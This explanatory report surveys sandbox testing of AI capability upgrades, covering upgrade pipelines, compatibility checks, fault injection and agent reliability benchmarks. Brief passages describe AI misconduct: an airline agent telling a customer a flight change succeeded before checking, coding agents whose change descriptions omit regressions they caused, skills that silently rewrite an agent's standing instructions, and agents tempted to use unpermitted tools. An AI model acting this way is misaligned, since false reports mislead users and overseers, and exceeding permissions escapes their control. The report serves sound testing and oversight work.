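# Sandbox testing of candidate AI capabilities under noise, delay and tool failure

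## What a sandbox test of a candidate capability is

Developers usually change an AI system one part at a time. They retrain a robot's grasping skill, rewrite a customer-service agent's routine for handling refunds, or keep the routine and replace the language model that runs it. Sandbox testing means running the new part in isolation before it replaces the old one, first on ordinary work and then under deliberate disturbances: noisy inputs, late responses, and tools that do not answer.

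Suppose an engineer produces version 1.3 of a warehouse robot arm's grasping skill. On the usual test objects, it grasps faster and succeeds more often than version 1.2. It also closes the gripper with 40% more force, which is still below the hard limit, and omits an optional alignment check that version 1.2 ran before each grasp. The arm's routine for backing out of a failed grasp relied on that check, so version 1.3 may do better on ordinary tasks and still leave the arm stuck after its first bad grasp. Somebody has to decide whether version 1.3 may replace version 1.2, and the higher score doesn't measure how well the arm recovers from failed grasps.

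The grasping skill is a capability, a replaceable, versioned unit that lets an AI system do something. Tool-using routines and model checkpoints (the saved parameters of a trained model) are also capabilities. Version 1.2 is the active version, the one in use. Version 1.3 is the candidate, which has been produced but not yet approved for use.

Deciding whether to admit a new component is easier for conventional software. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that a web service with deterministic logic gives the same output for the same input, so a unit test can settle whether it is correct. A retrained skill has no changelog, and its behaviour shifts with every round of training, so testers have to judge it from a sample of runs, which can mislead them. On simulated robot tasks, the paper's gate (the rule that admits or refuses a candidate)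 refused all twelve planted regressions, but also 22.5% of the sound candidates. The paper adds that the way the gate was calibrated nearly guaranteed that it would catch all twelve.

### What the sandbox contains

In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may reach. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox for AI testing more broadly, as a controlled, instrumented environment with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The paper represents this sandbox as an eight-part tuple, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), and illustrates the parts with a mobile warehouse robot on a test stand, where the real controller drives a real gripper inside a partly simulated world.

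| Part | Meaning | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The robot's deployed controller |
| E | Environment model | A modelled warehouse, coupled to a real gripper with a contained load |
| B | Boundary | A separate network segment and a guarded work cell |
| C | Inputs and disturbances the tester can set | Object placements, injected delays |
| M | Monitors | Records of force and of command times |
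| I | Means of intervention | A safety relay that trips when contact exceeds the limit |
| A | Preserved evidence | Traces, controller version, gripper calibration |
| R | Residual risk | Human contact, and combinations of delays that nobody tried |

The table can also serve as a checklist for judging another team's test. A write-up with nothing under R is suspect, since no tester tries every combination of delays. Gaps under A can be just as damaging. Singh and colleagues give the example of a complete force record that cannot support a claim about safe contact because the calibration file is missing.

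A simulator supplies E, a model of the world, and perhaps some of C, so it is not a sandbox by itself. A benchmark fixes tasks and a scoring rule so that people can compare systems, but it may have no boundary or means of intervention. Many sandboxes contain both a simulator and a benchmark.

### The seven stages of an upgrade

The sandbox is one step on a longer road. An upgrade pipeline designed for robot capabilities, with evidence so far only from simulation, has seven stages:

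1. Registration. The candidate enters a version registry together with its origin, its permissions and its dependencies. The robot cannot call it yet.
2. Compatibility validation. The system checks whether the candidate fits its surroundings in interface, permissions, behaviour and recoverability.
3. Sandbox evaluation. The candidate runs in isolation, on ordinary tasks and under planned disturbances.
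4. Shadow deployment. The candidate receives the same live inputs as the active version and computes its own response, but only the active version acts.
5. Gated activation. A rule weighs the evidence against the deployment profile, the setting for which somebody wants to admit the candidate. The gate may admit a candidate in simulation, attach conditions to it on a real robot, and refuse it in a workspace shared with people.
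6. Online monitoring. The new version is now in use but still on probation. If its behaviour drifts, the system can restrict it, call in a person or start a rollback.
7. Rollback and audit. The system restores the previous version when the drift is unacceptable, and the candidate's whole history goes on record.

The stages do not strictly follow their numbered order. A check of the interface can rely mostly on what the candidate's developers declare about its inputs and outputs, but a check of behaviour needs actual runs from the sandbox or from shadow deployment, so validation and sandbox evaluation overlap in practice. A candidate with inconclusive evidence also drops back to a lower-trust state, from which it may enter the sandbox again.

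In a sandbox, the tester controls the conditions, unlike in related methods such as shadow deployment. During shadow deployment, the inputs are whatever happens to arrive, so a tester who wants to know how version 1.3 copes with a camera that lags by half a second may have to wait a long time for one. In the sandbox, the tester can set the lag directly. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents that pass messages to each other, gives the same reason for injecting communication faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

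### Three modes of running

A sandbox run takes one of three forms. The first uses canonical tasks, which are ordinary test tasks run without interference. These runs measure the candidate's nominal performance, which is the baseline for the other two forms. Without that baseline, a tester who sees version 1.3 drop a box under sensor noise cannot tell whether the noise caused the drop.

In perturbation mode, the tester adds structured perturbations, which are planned, repeatable disturbances of known type, strength and timing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies this to software agents, with a benchmark of seven fault classes that include timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed output and stale context. An intensity parameter λ rises from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and applies to each tool step where a fault is possible,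 so longer tasks tend to encounter more faults. If λ is treated as the independent probability of a fault at each of n steps, the probability of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.2, a task with one tool call would then encounter a fault in 20% of runs, and a task with five calls in about 67%.

A test can be repeated exactly by reusing its seed, the number that fixes a random sequence. In the same benchmark, the seed for each possible fault depends on the task, trial, step and intensity, among other things. All the methods under comparison share one set of trial seeds, but each fault's seed also depends on the method's name, so two methods could get different faults on the same task. When comparing a candidate with an active version, it would be better to leave the version out of the seed so that both face the same schedule of faults.

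The remaining mode tests permissions and unsafe behaviour. The tester deliberately sets up situations where breaking a rule is possible or even convenient. For example, the arm might have a shortcut through a forbidden zone, or an agent might be able to finish a task sooner by calling a tool it has no right to use. Ordinary tasks may never create these situations, so a candidate can pass them without showing whether it would break the rule.

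Every run leaves a trace, the full record of its inputs, actions, tool calls, errors, timings and outcome. Timings are easy to neglect, but an example in *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why they matter. An airline agent asks a tool to change a reservation; the testers suppress the change but let the tool report success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight change went through and only then reads the unchanged reservation. In another, it makes the same claim with the unchanged reservation already in its context. A table of outcomes would list both runs as the same failure, whereas the traces show whether the agent read the reservation before or after making the claim. The tester also uses the traces to compute the sandbox's five outputs: success, violations, anomalies, retries and recovery.

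### Origins in fault injection and chaos engineering

Engineers deliberately caused faults in computers long before anyone did so with language models. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, an April 1997 article by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, surveyed the methods of the time. Hardware methods used probes to force a chip's pins to a fixed value, or heavy-ion radiation to flip bits inside it. Software methods used a program to overwrite memory or registers while the system ran. The article's general scheme has an injector, which draws the type, place and time of each fault from a library; a generator, which gives the target realistic work; and a monitor, which tracks the effects. A modern sandbox has the same parts, with canonical tasks as the workload.

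Two of the tools in the survey are still useful examples for testers. FIST, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber with one processor directly under the radiation source, and used the other as a reference to detect changes. Ferrari, from the University of Texas at Austin, injected faults through software. Many of the faults its users placed in system libraries went undetected because the workload seldom used those libraries. If the test tasks rarely use a part of the system, a disturbance there will look harmless even when it isn't.

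Hsueh and colleagues also state that fault injection is suited only to studying emulated faults and cannot supply measures such as the mean time between failures. The same limit applies to sandbox tests. If a candidate recovers from nine in ten injected tool outages, that figure applies to those outages and cannot be used to predict how often the deployed system will fail, because the tester chose how many outages there would be.

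Chaos engineering applied the method to large internet services. Netflix publicly described its "Simian Army" of failure-causing programs in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025). In 2017 a Netflix team, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, set out the principles in *Chaos Engineering*, which describes a discipline of experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. The discipline's best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines, but only during working hours, when engineers can respond. The paper argues that developers are strongly tempted to test the "happy path", on which no input causes an error, and cites a study that attributed 92% of catastrophic failures to the mishandling of non-fatal errors.

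An experiment of this kind starts from a measure of the system's normal health. For Netflix, that was the number of video streams customers started each second. Suppose the engineers want to know whether viewers can do without the service that remembers where they stopped watching. They pick a small share of users, make every request to that service fail for half of them, and leave the other half alone. If both groups keep starting streams at about the same rate, the service is not critical. In a sandbox test, the tester has to run both the candidate and the active version with and without the disturbance, since a drop in the candidate's performance under noise means little if the active version's performance drops just as far.

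Unlike sandbox testing, chaos engineering runs experiments in production. Basiri and colleagues insist on this because no test environment completely reproduces the real one. At Netflix, a failed experiment makes a viewer lose their place in a film, and engineers can limit the failure to a few users. A robot arm that grips too hard can injure someone. Testers also can't run two versions of a skill on one arm at the same time, as they can show two versions of a web page to different users. They therefore accept a less realistic setting in order to contain failures, and the pipeline uses shadow deployment to recover some of the lost realism.

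### Robot skills and agents with tools

Researchers now apply fault injection to both main kinds of candidate. *Alpha* (2026) covers simulated robot arms for which a language model turns an instruction into a plan of approach, grasp, transfer and release. It injects faults at four points: late sensor data, a slipping grip, a target position that the arm's joints cannot reach, and corrupted output from the planner. A wrapper around the system injects the faults, so the robot's controller and the prompts stay unchanged. This matters when comparing versions, because adapting a system for the test would mean testing something other than what will be deployed.

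A test's findings also depend on where the disturbance enters. Much robustness testing of vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements, changes the robot's inputs, such as lighting, camera angle, wording or sensor noise. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) instead locks a joint, limits its range or raises its friction. The same command may then produce a different movement, which a sandbox that perturbs only the inputs would miss.

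Tests of language-model agents usually inject faults into calls to outside tools, such as databases, booking systems or search engines. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos-engineering principles in evaluating such agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) criticizes existing tool-use benchmarks for assuming that tools respond correctly and on time. Its fault injector sits between the agent and the tool, at the interface of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and requires no change to the agent. The paper draws its mix of faults from incidents in 1,774 MCP software repositories and distinguishes persistent, temporary and intermittent faults.

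An agent's developers also face the question of replacement more often than their own code would suggest. They may revise the written skill, or a supplier may release a new model or alter a tool's interface, and any of these changes may affect behaviour that somebody had approved. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) re-runs the same template tests after every such change. The evaluation fills placeholders in the templates from the live system at run time, so a test of whether the agent read the database back before allocating anything works for both version 1.0 and version 1.7 of a skill. The results could help developers decide whether to release a new version, but the study did not try them on real release decisions.

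## Compatibility checks before the sandbox and what they leave untested

Version 1.3 of the grasping skill must be compatible with the robot before its success rate matters. The planner must be able to call it, the existing rules must cover what it does, it must behave roughly as the rest of the system expects, and the robot must be able to recover when a grasp fails. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents the seven-stage upgrade pipeline, which includes one compatibility check for each requirement.

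### What each check reads

In this design, every capability has a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists its version, inputs and outputs, calling format, permissions, recovery arrangements and dependencies. The interface and policy checks rely mostly on the manifest. The behavioural check needs traces of actual runs, and the recovery check needs both the manifest and traces.

| Check | What it examines | Possible outcomes |
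|---|---|---|
| Interface | Input and output types, calling format, conditions before and after a call, dependencies | Compatible, conditional, incompatible |
| Policy | Permissions, coverage by existing rules, deployment profile, authority | Compatible, conditional, review, incompatible |
| Behaviour | Success, timing, retries, violations, anomalies and recoveries in the traces | Compatible, suspicious, incompatible |
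| Recovery | Rollback, fallback, safe abort, whether the monitor can recognise a failure | Compatible, conditional, fragile, incompatible |

A candidate passes the interface check if the current system can call it without modification. The result is "conditional" if the candidate needs only a limited adaptation, and "incompatible" if it needs changes to the planner or the runtime (the software that executes and supervises capabilities).

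The policy check measures coverage, the fraction of the candidate's reachable modes of execution that the current rules constrain. If a skill can run in twenty ways and the rules constrain nineteen of them, its coverage is 0.95. The candidate must exceed a required coverage and have no high-risk mode outside the rules, so this skill would still fail if its one unconstrained mode drove the motors directly. The count of twenty is the weak point, because developers can list only the modes they know about and an unlisted mode doesn't lower the figure.

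For behaviour, the check summarises each version's traces as six averages:

B = (μ_succ, μ_time, μ_retry, μ_viol, μ_anom, μ_recover)

The averages cover success, execution time, retries, violations, anomalies and how often recovery procedures start. The drift between two versions is Δ_B = d(B_old, B_new), where B is a version's set of averages and d is a measure of distance. A candidate counts as suspicious, and can fail this check, if its success rate improves on the active version's while its safety-related averages get sharply worse. The recovery check combines ratings for rollback, fallback, safe abort and failure detection into a readiness score ρ. Qin and colleagues specify neither d nor the formula for ρ, so a team that adopts the checks has to choose both, and should do so before it sees any results.

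A candidate reported to have "passed the compatibility checks" before it entered the sandbox can have passed only the static part of them. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its pipeline summary puts all four checks before the sandbox, but its list of lifecycle states labels a candidate "validated" once it has passed the interface and policy checks. Anyone reviewing an upgrade therefore needs to know which checks a claim of compatibility refers to.

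### How the results combine

The results go through a fixed sequence of rules, and the first one that applies settles the recommendation:

1. Incompatible interface: reject.
2. Incompatible policy: reject.
3. Policy result of "review": refer the candidate to a supervisor.
4. Incompatible behaviour: sandbox only.
5. Incompatible recovery: sandbox or review.
6. Conditional behaviour or fragile recovery: shadow deployment.
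7. None of the above: recommend activation, subject to the later stages.

A high score on one check can't make up for a failure on another. Running the checks before the sandbox also saves simulator time, since a candidate that the planner cannot call never reaches the simulator.

The procedure printed by Qin and colleagues contains a mistake. The behavioural check can return "suspicious", but rule 6 tests for "conditional", which that check never returns. A suspicious candidate would therefore reach rule 7 and be recommended for activation. So would a candidate with a conditional result for interface, policy or recovery, although they write elsewhere that conditional candidates need limits such as simulation-only use or human approval. An implementation should have a rule for every outcome and default to review, not activation, when no rule applies.

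The gripper example shows why the behavioural and recovery checks matter. The planner can call version 1.3 as before, and neither its stronger grip nor the missing alignment check breaks a rule. In the traces, however, the anomaly rate rises from 0.05 to 0.18 because the stronger grip often comes close to a violation. The recovery score also falls, because the alignment check was the rollback procedure's only precondition. A static check could find this recovery problem only if somebody had recorded in the manifest that rollback depends on the alignment check.

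### The screening experiment

Qin and colleagues tested the checks on a robot arm in PyBullet, a physics simulator, and used ROS 2, a common robot software framework, to carry the messages. The arm had three families of skills: grasping an object, aligning it with a target and placing it. For each family they made six benign candidates, such as a steadier or faster grasp, and eight faulty ones, for a total of 18 benign and 24 faulty candidates. They set the thresholds on a separate development set with two benign and two faulty candidates per family.

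The screening accepted all 18 benign candidates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. Of those blocked, 12 failed on interface or policy, which a check can read from a manifest, and six failed on behaviour. The scores below are for one example of each faulty type, both marginal types, and the benign type with the lowest composite (the paper's overall score).

| Candidate | Interface | Policy | Behaviour | Recovery | Composite | Decision |
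|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.997 | Accept |
| Interface drift | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.824 | Reject |
| Permission expansion | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.957 | Reject |
| Behavioural regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.936 | Reject |
| Marginal, first type | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.963 | Accept |
| Marginal, second type | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.961 | Accept |

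The thresholds were 0.95 for interface, 0.90 for policy, 0.85 for behaviour and 0.80 for recovery, according to the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the policy and behaviour values, but the decisions would be the same with either set.

The permission expansion candidate requests more authority than the rules cover, but its composite score of 0.957 is only 0.006 below that of a marginal candidate that the screening accepted. Its three perfect scores almost offset its policy score of 0.83. A single cutoff of 0.95 on the composite would have let it through. The separate policy threshold of 0.90 rules it out regardless of its other scores.

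A stricter cutoff of 0.98 on the composite would have sorted every candidate in the experiment correctly, but only because the benign candidates score almost exactly 1 on everything. A real improvement usually changes something, even if only the timing, and would score lower. The composite is more useful for the marginal candidates, which pass every threshold but lose a little on three of the four scores. A sensible gate would keep the separate thresholds and add a limit on total drift, beyond which a candidate needs more testing. The paper doesn't give the composite's formula, and the published values are close to a plain average but don't match it.

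Small drifts can also build up across upgrades. Qin and colleagues describe a candidate that raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the check's threshold of 0.05. Because the check compares each candidate only with the version then in use, five such upgrades in a row could raise the rate from 0.05 to 0.25 without failing a comparison. Testers can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

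The experiment's 42 candidates amount to fourteen types, because the researchers applied the same structural changes to each of the three families, which gave the families identical scores. The screening caught six of the eight faulty types. The researchers planted faults of the kinds that the checks look for, and they acknowledge that this could make the checks appear more effective than they are.

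The timings also make it unlikely that the screening ran each candidate in the sandbox. Screening all 42 candidates took 2.7 milliseconds, while a sandbox evaluation of one candidate took about 3 milliseconds and a full evaluation with PyBullet's physics took 2 to 5 seconds. The behavioural scores used in screening probably came from properties the researchers had assigned to the planted candidates. If so, the experiment shows that the thresholds sort known scores as intended, but does not test how well real traces would produce those scores.

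It also provides no evidence that the recovery check works. The paper describes a candidate pool with two degraded-recovery types in each family, but the per-candidate scores list two marginal types instead. The lowest recovery score is 0.97, far above the threshold of 0.80, so this check blocked nothing. The paper reports that six of the 24 faulty candidates showed exactly the gripper's pattern, but no candidate's scores match it. The behavioural regressions have perfect recovery scores and the marginal types lose only 0.03, so the gripper is best read as an illustration.

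The paper reports that later stages caught the six faulty candidates that passed the compatibility checks, but it is inconsistent about which stages. One passage names the sandbox, shadow deployment and online monitoring, another names only shadow deployment and monitoring, and the appendix names the sandbox or shadow deployment. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the six the sandbox stopped.

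### How far to trust a declaration

Developers of ordinary software have the longest record of declaring compatibility. Under semantic versioning, they raise the first part of a version number, as from 2.4 to 3.0, when a release may break programs that depend on it. Other releases are supposed to be safe. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of library releases contained breaking changes despite their labels. *Breaking Bad?* (2021), a replication study on Maven Central, a large repository of Java libraries, found better compliance, with 83.4% of upgrades following the convention. Still, 20.1% of the supposedly safe releases contained breaking changes, although the share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

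Those changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used the libraries, since most programs never called the parts that changed. The programs that did call them were very likely to break. The effect of replacing a capability similarly depends on which parts of the old version the planner and the recovery routines use. The Java study also concerns changes to declarations, which a tool can find by comparing two versions of the code. That comparison would miss a change in how a retrained grasping skill moves if its declarations stayed the same.

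Agent skills are harder to check. A skill is a folder with instructions for a language-model agent in a file called SKILL.md, often with scripts that the agent can run. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose header could be parsed, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill's files could do. Skills on one marketplace declared tools about twice as often as skills on the other, but 88% of their declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on the other.

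Researchers had found the opposite problem on older platforms such as Android, where developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocked whatever an app had not requested, whereas a skill's tool list restricts nothing and only spares the user some confirmation prompts. A policy check that reads declarations is therefore much more informative if the runtime blocks whatever the developer did not declare.

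Pandey and colleagues also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the sandbox recorded shell use for only about one in twelve. The first figure may be too high because a language model estimated it from the files. The sandbox figure excludes behaviour that a single session didn't trigger. In one family of skills, a setup script writes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no skill file mentions the script, so the sandbox run never started it. Testers can use the gap to choose their permission tests, building situations around each capability that the files contain but ordinary runs never used.

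Even an accurate list of permissions may not show whether a skill's access is appropriate. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. Reading a user's contacts makes sense for sending invitations, but not for correcting a letter. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a related gap between what a user approves when installing a skill and what the skill can do later. A skill that can write files can alter the standing instructions the agent reads in future sessions, and so change the agent's behaviour even when the skill isn't running. A sandbox test should therefore compare the files outside the candidate's own folder before and after each run.

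### Defects that matter and defects that don't

Skills often contradict their own documentation. In *SkillSpec*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the documented behavior of 515 skills with what their instructions and code did, tested the suspected defects in a sandbox and then reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 763 defects in 239 skills. In 91.6% of the 417 code defects, the stated intention was sound but the code departed from it. One skill was described as joining several audio files into an audiobook, but its function deleted the originals after joining them. An interface check would have missed the deletion because the inputs and outputs matched the description. A sandbox test that checked only that the audiobook existed would miss it too.

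Other counts of defective skills are higher, mostly because they use broader definitions. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, found at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 public skill files, but they measured the files against a specification and best-practice advice. Some of those defects have practical effects. In a test with 20,000 skills, a skill was easier to retrieve for a matching task when its description met the rules. A developer still can't tell from such a count how often a skill will fail.

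Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, tested the connection between static inconsistencies and runtime risks. They confirmed 1,182 contradictions in 575 skills, for example between a skill's instructions and its scripts. They then built 49 tasks, each around one contradiction, and gave them to three language models without the skill, with the original skill and with a repaired version. Repairing the skill raised the average score by 0.136 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

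The models read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the difference came from what they did next. Haiku failed by following the contradiction in 30% of runs, Qwen in 24% and DeepSeek in 12%. The result weakens the case for rejecting a candidate over every flaw that a static check finds. It also means that approval of a skill applies only to the model that ran it in the test. If a stronger model had been working around a bad script, switching to a cheaper model could expose the fault even though the skill hadn't changed.

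### Model updates behind an unchanged interface

A new model can score better overall and still get things wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each such loss a negative flip, and measures the rate among the items that the old model answered correctly:

negative flip rate = (items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (items the old model got right)

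Suppose the old model solves 80 tasks out of 100 and the new one solves 85. The new model may have gained ten tasks and lost five of the original 80, which is a negative flip rate of 6.25% even though the overall score rose by five points. The study found no signal that predicts these losses for every update, so testers have to compare the two versions task by task.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in six families of models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. With one prompt, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements that the older model had got right. Losses were much higher with a different prompt in nearly every family, so a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the rate with another. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct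 judgements. The recovery check confirms that the old version can still be loaded but doesn't measure what users would lose by returning to it.

Some changes in a model's output break the surrounding software even when the answer is correct. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which several versions of Claude received the same programming prompts. One version wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, another wrapped its output in an extra object, and two changed the type of error their code raised. A manifest entry that reads "returns code" would be identical for all of them. The paper also describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. It presents this as a possible sign of a silent change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could explain it just as well.

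Candidates written by coding agents need the same comparison. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long chains of change requests and recorded where each chain first went wrong. For every model, the most common first failure was a regression, in which the agent made the requested change but broke something else. Regressions made up 37% to 55% of first failures, though these shares are approximate because language models classified the failures. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases, the broken behaviour came from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had written it itself, in a conversation it could no longer see. A changelog for such a candidate could describe the requested change accurately and omit the damage. The sandbox tasks therefore have to cover what the active version already does well, including functions that the candidate's developer never meant to change.

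## Why success on canonical tasks can hide fragility

Canonical tasks can miss a serious weakness in the candidate even if they cover everything the active version does well. On an ordinary task, the camera works, the box is where the planner expects it, and every tool responds. Error handling rarely runs under those conditions, so a candidate can lose some of it and still get a perfect score. Version 1.3, for example, lost an alignment check that matters only after a grasp has failed.

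A success also doesn't show how close the candidate came to failing. Suppose the gripper's hard limit is 20 newtons, version 1.2 closes with 10 newtons, and version 1.3 closes with 14. Both lift the box, so each scores one success. If a faulty force sensor then makes the arm grip 7 newtons too hard, version 1.2 reaches 17 newtons and version 1.3 reaches 21, which is over the limit.

Tuning a candidate on canonical tasks could make both problems worse. Checks, retries and slow approaches take time and seldom change the result of an ordinary task, so selecting for speed and success favours versions without them. Part of the measured improvement would then come from losing that safety margin. This effect is inferred from the selection criteria, not measured. A candidate can also get faster harmlessly, for instance by taking a shorter path, and its canonical score would be the same either way.

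Qin and colleagues simulated six rounds of upgrades. Activating every new version at once gave 72.9% task success, compared with 67.4% under the full pipeline. But by the last round, the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% without the pipeline and was still zero with it. The researchers planted the unsafe candidates, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often real upgrades go wrong. The simulation does show that a system can score higher on its tasks while it accumulates unsafe parts.

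### A rare fault in numbers

Ordinary runs can hide a large drop in how often a system recovers from faults. In an invented example, each task makes five calls to a tool, and each call has an independent 1% chance of failing. The share of runs with at least one fault is q = 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The active version and the candidate both complete every run that has no fault. When a fault occurs, the active version recovers 80% of the time and the candidate only 40%.

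If s is the success rate without faults and r the success rate with them, then

overall success = (1 − q)s + qr

This gives success rates of 99.0% for the active version and 97.1% for the candidate. In 100 ordinary runs of each version, only about five would include a fault, and a tester could expect one failure from the active version and three from the candidate. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the candidate would succeed at least as often as the active version in about 23% of such comparisons.

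If the tester instead forces a fault in every run, the same 100 runs should give about 80 recoveries for the active version and 40 for the candidate. That 40-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

An improvement elsewhere can hide the loss completely. If the candidate also raised fault-free success from 95% to 98%, its overall success on ordinary runs would be 95.2%, compared with 94.3% for the active version, even though it recovered from faults half as often.

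A two-point difference in success rate means almost 200 more failures a day for a service with 10,000 daily runs. Faults can also occur together. During an outage, nearly every run encounters one, and the difference for users may be closer to 40 points than to 2.

### Repeated success and the reliability surface

A language-model agent can succeed on a task once and fail on the next attempt, so testers run each task several times and estimate pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. The similarly named pass@k is usually the probability that at least one run succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. The two are equal when k is 1, and papers often report that figure as pass@1.

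If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed, pass^k, is pᵏ. In the invented example, the active version has a 91% chance of completing all ten runs and the candidate has a 74% chance, although their single-run scores differ by only two points. Estimating pass^k still takes many runs because most runs encounter no fault.

Two agents with the same average success rate can also have different values of pass^k. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks has a pass^2 of 90%, while one that fails each task a tenth of the time has a pass^2 of 81%. The first is easier to manage, because its operators can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

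Repetition alone doesn't create faults or change how users phrase their requests. *ReliabilityBench* combines all three in what it calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, at task-perturbation level ε and fault intensity λ

A conventional benchmark score is the single point R(1, 0, 0). At ε = 0.1, the tester replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the user's conditions. At ε = 0.2, the tester also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. The fault intensity λ sets how often tool calls fail. At λ = 0.2, 17.5% of calls fail in the benchmark's configuration.

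Success depends on the final state of the system. If the task is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, the right reservation must exist at the end, however the user phrased the request and whatever steps the agent took. Testing with both ε and λ above zero matters because an agent might cope with odd wording or a failed tool, but not both at once.

### What ReliabilityBench found

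The benchmark's experiment covers only a small part of the surface. It tested two types of agent on two models, using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per setting. A further test of individual fault types brought the total to 1,280 episodes.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. Half the runs in each set had tool faults, so the 96.9% was not measured under clean conditions, although one of the paper's charts labels it as clean. In the separate test with a mixture of tool faults, the agents completed 96.25% of runs. Changes to the request therefore seem to have reduced success more than tool faults did.

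ReAct, the simpler agent, alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while Reflexion also reviews its own failures and revises its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%) and made more additional tool calls per fault. The paper presents this as evidence that simpler agents hold up better under stress. With so few faults, though, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points in Reflexion's favour to 31 in ReAct's. These results are a reason to test recovery when adding self-reflection to an agent, but they don't show that recovery will get worse.

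The paper also claims that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, and advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Its own results don't support this. The largest gap it reports is in travel and online shopping, where success falls from 87.5% for a single run to 75.0% for two in a row, a difference of 12.5 points or an overestimate of about 17%. Scheduling showed no gap. The gap might well reach 20% with more repetitions, but the experiment stopped at two. The figures also don't fit the stated five tasks per domain, though four tasks with two runs each would produce them if a single run failed.

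Both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current agents.

### Whether more capable models are more robust

More recent evidence suggests that better models are usually more robust, but not reliably enough to replace testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research and reasoning tasks from GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, then paraphrased the instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults. They measured robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so that a model with low ordinary accuracy doesn't appear fragile for that reason alone.

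Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases. An overall reliability score, which combined consistency, robustness and how well the models predicted their own success, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary their approach more because they have more ways to solve a task.

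Most models scored close to the maximum for tool faults, but their scores still differed clearly when the instructions were reworded. The high fault scores need some caution because, in the published pseudocode, the fault injector itself makes most of the recoveries. The test starts a fault on 20% of calls, but the injector then retries up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of restoring the call. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an error reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their disturbances cover only a subset of those that agents meet in practice.

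*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon has long tasks across several software applications. Each disturbance removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in either the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the description of a tool. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when disturbed. The average drop was 21.8% of a model's ordinary score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

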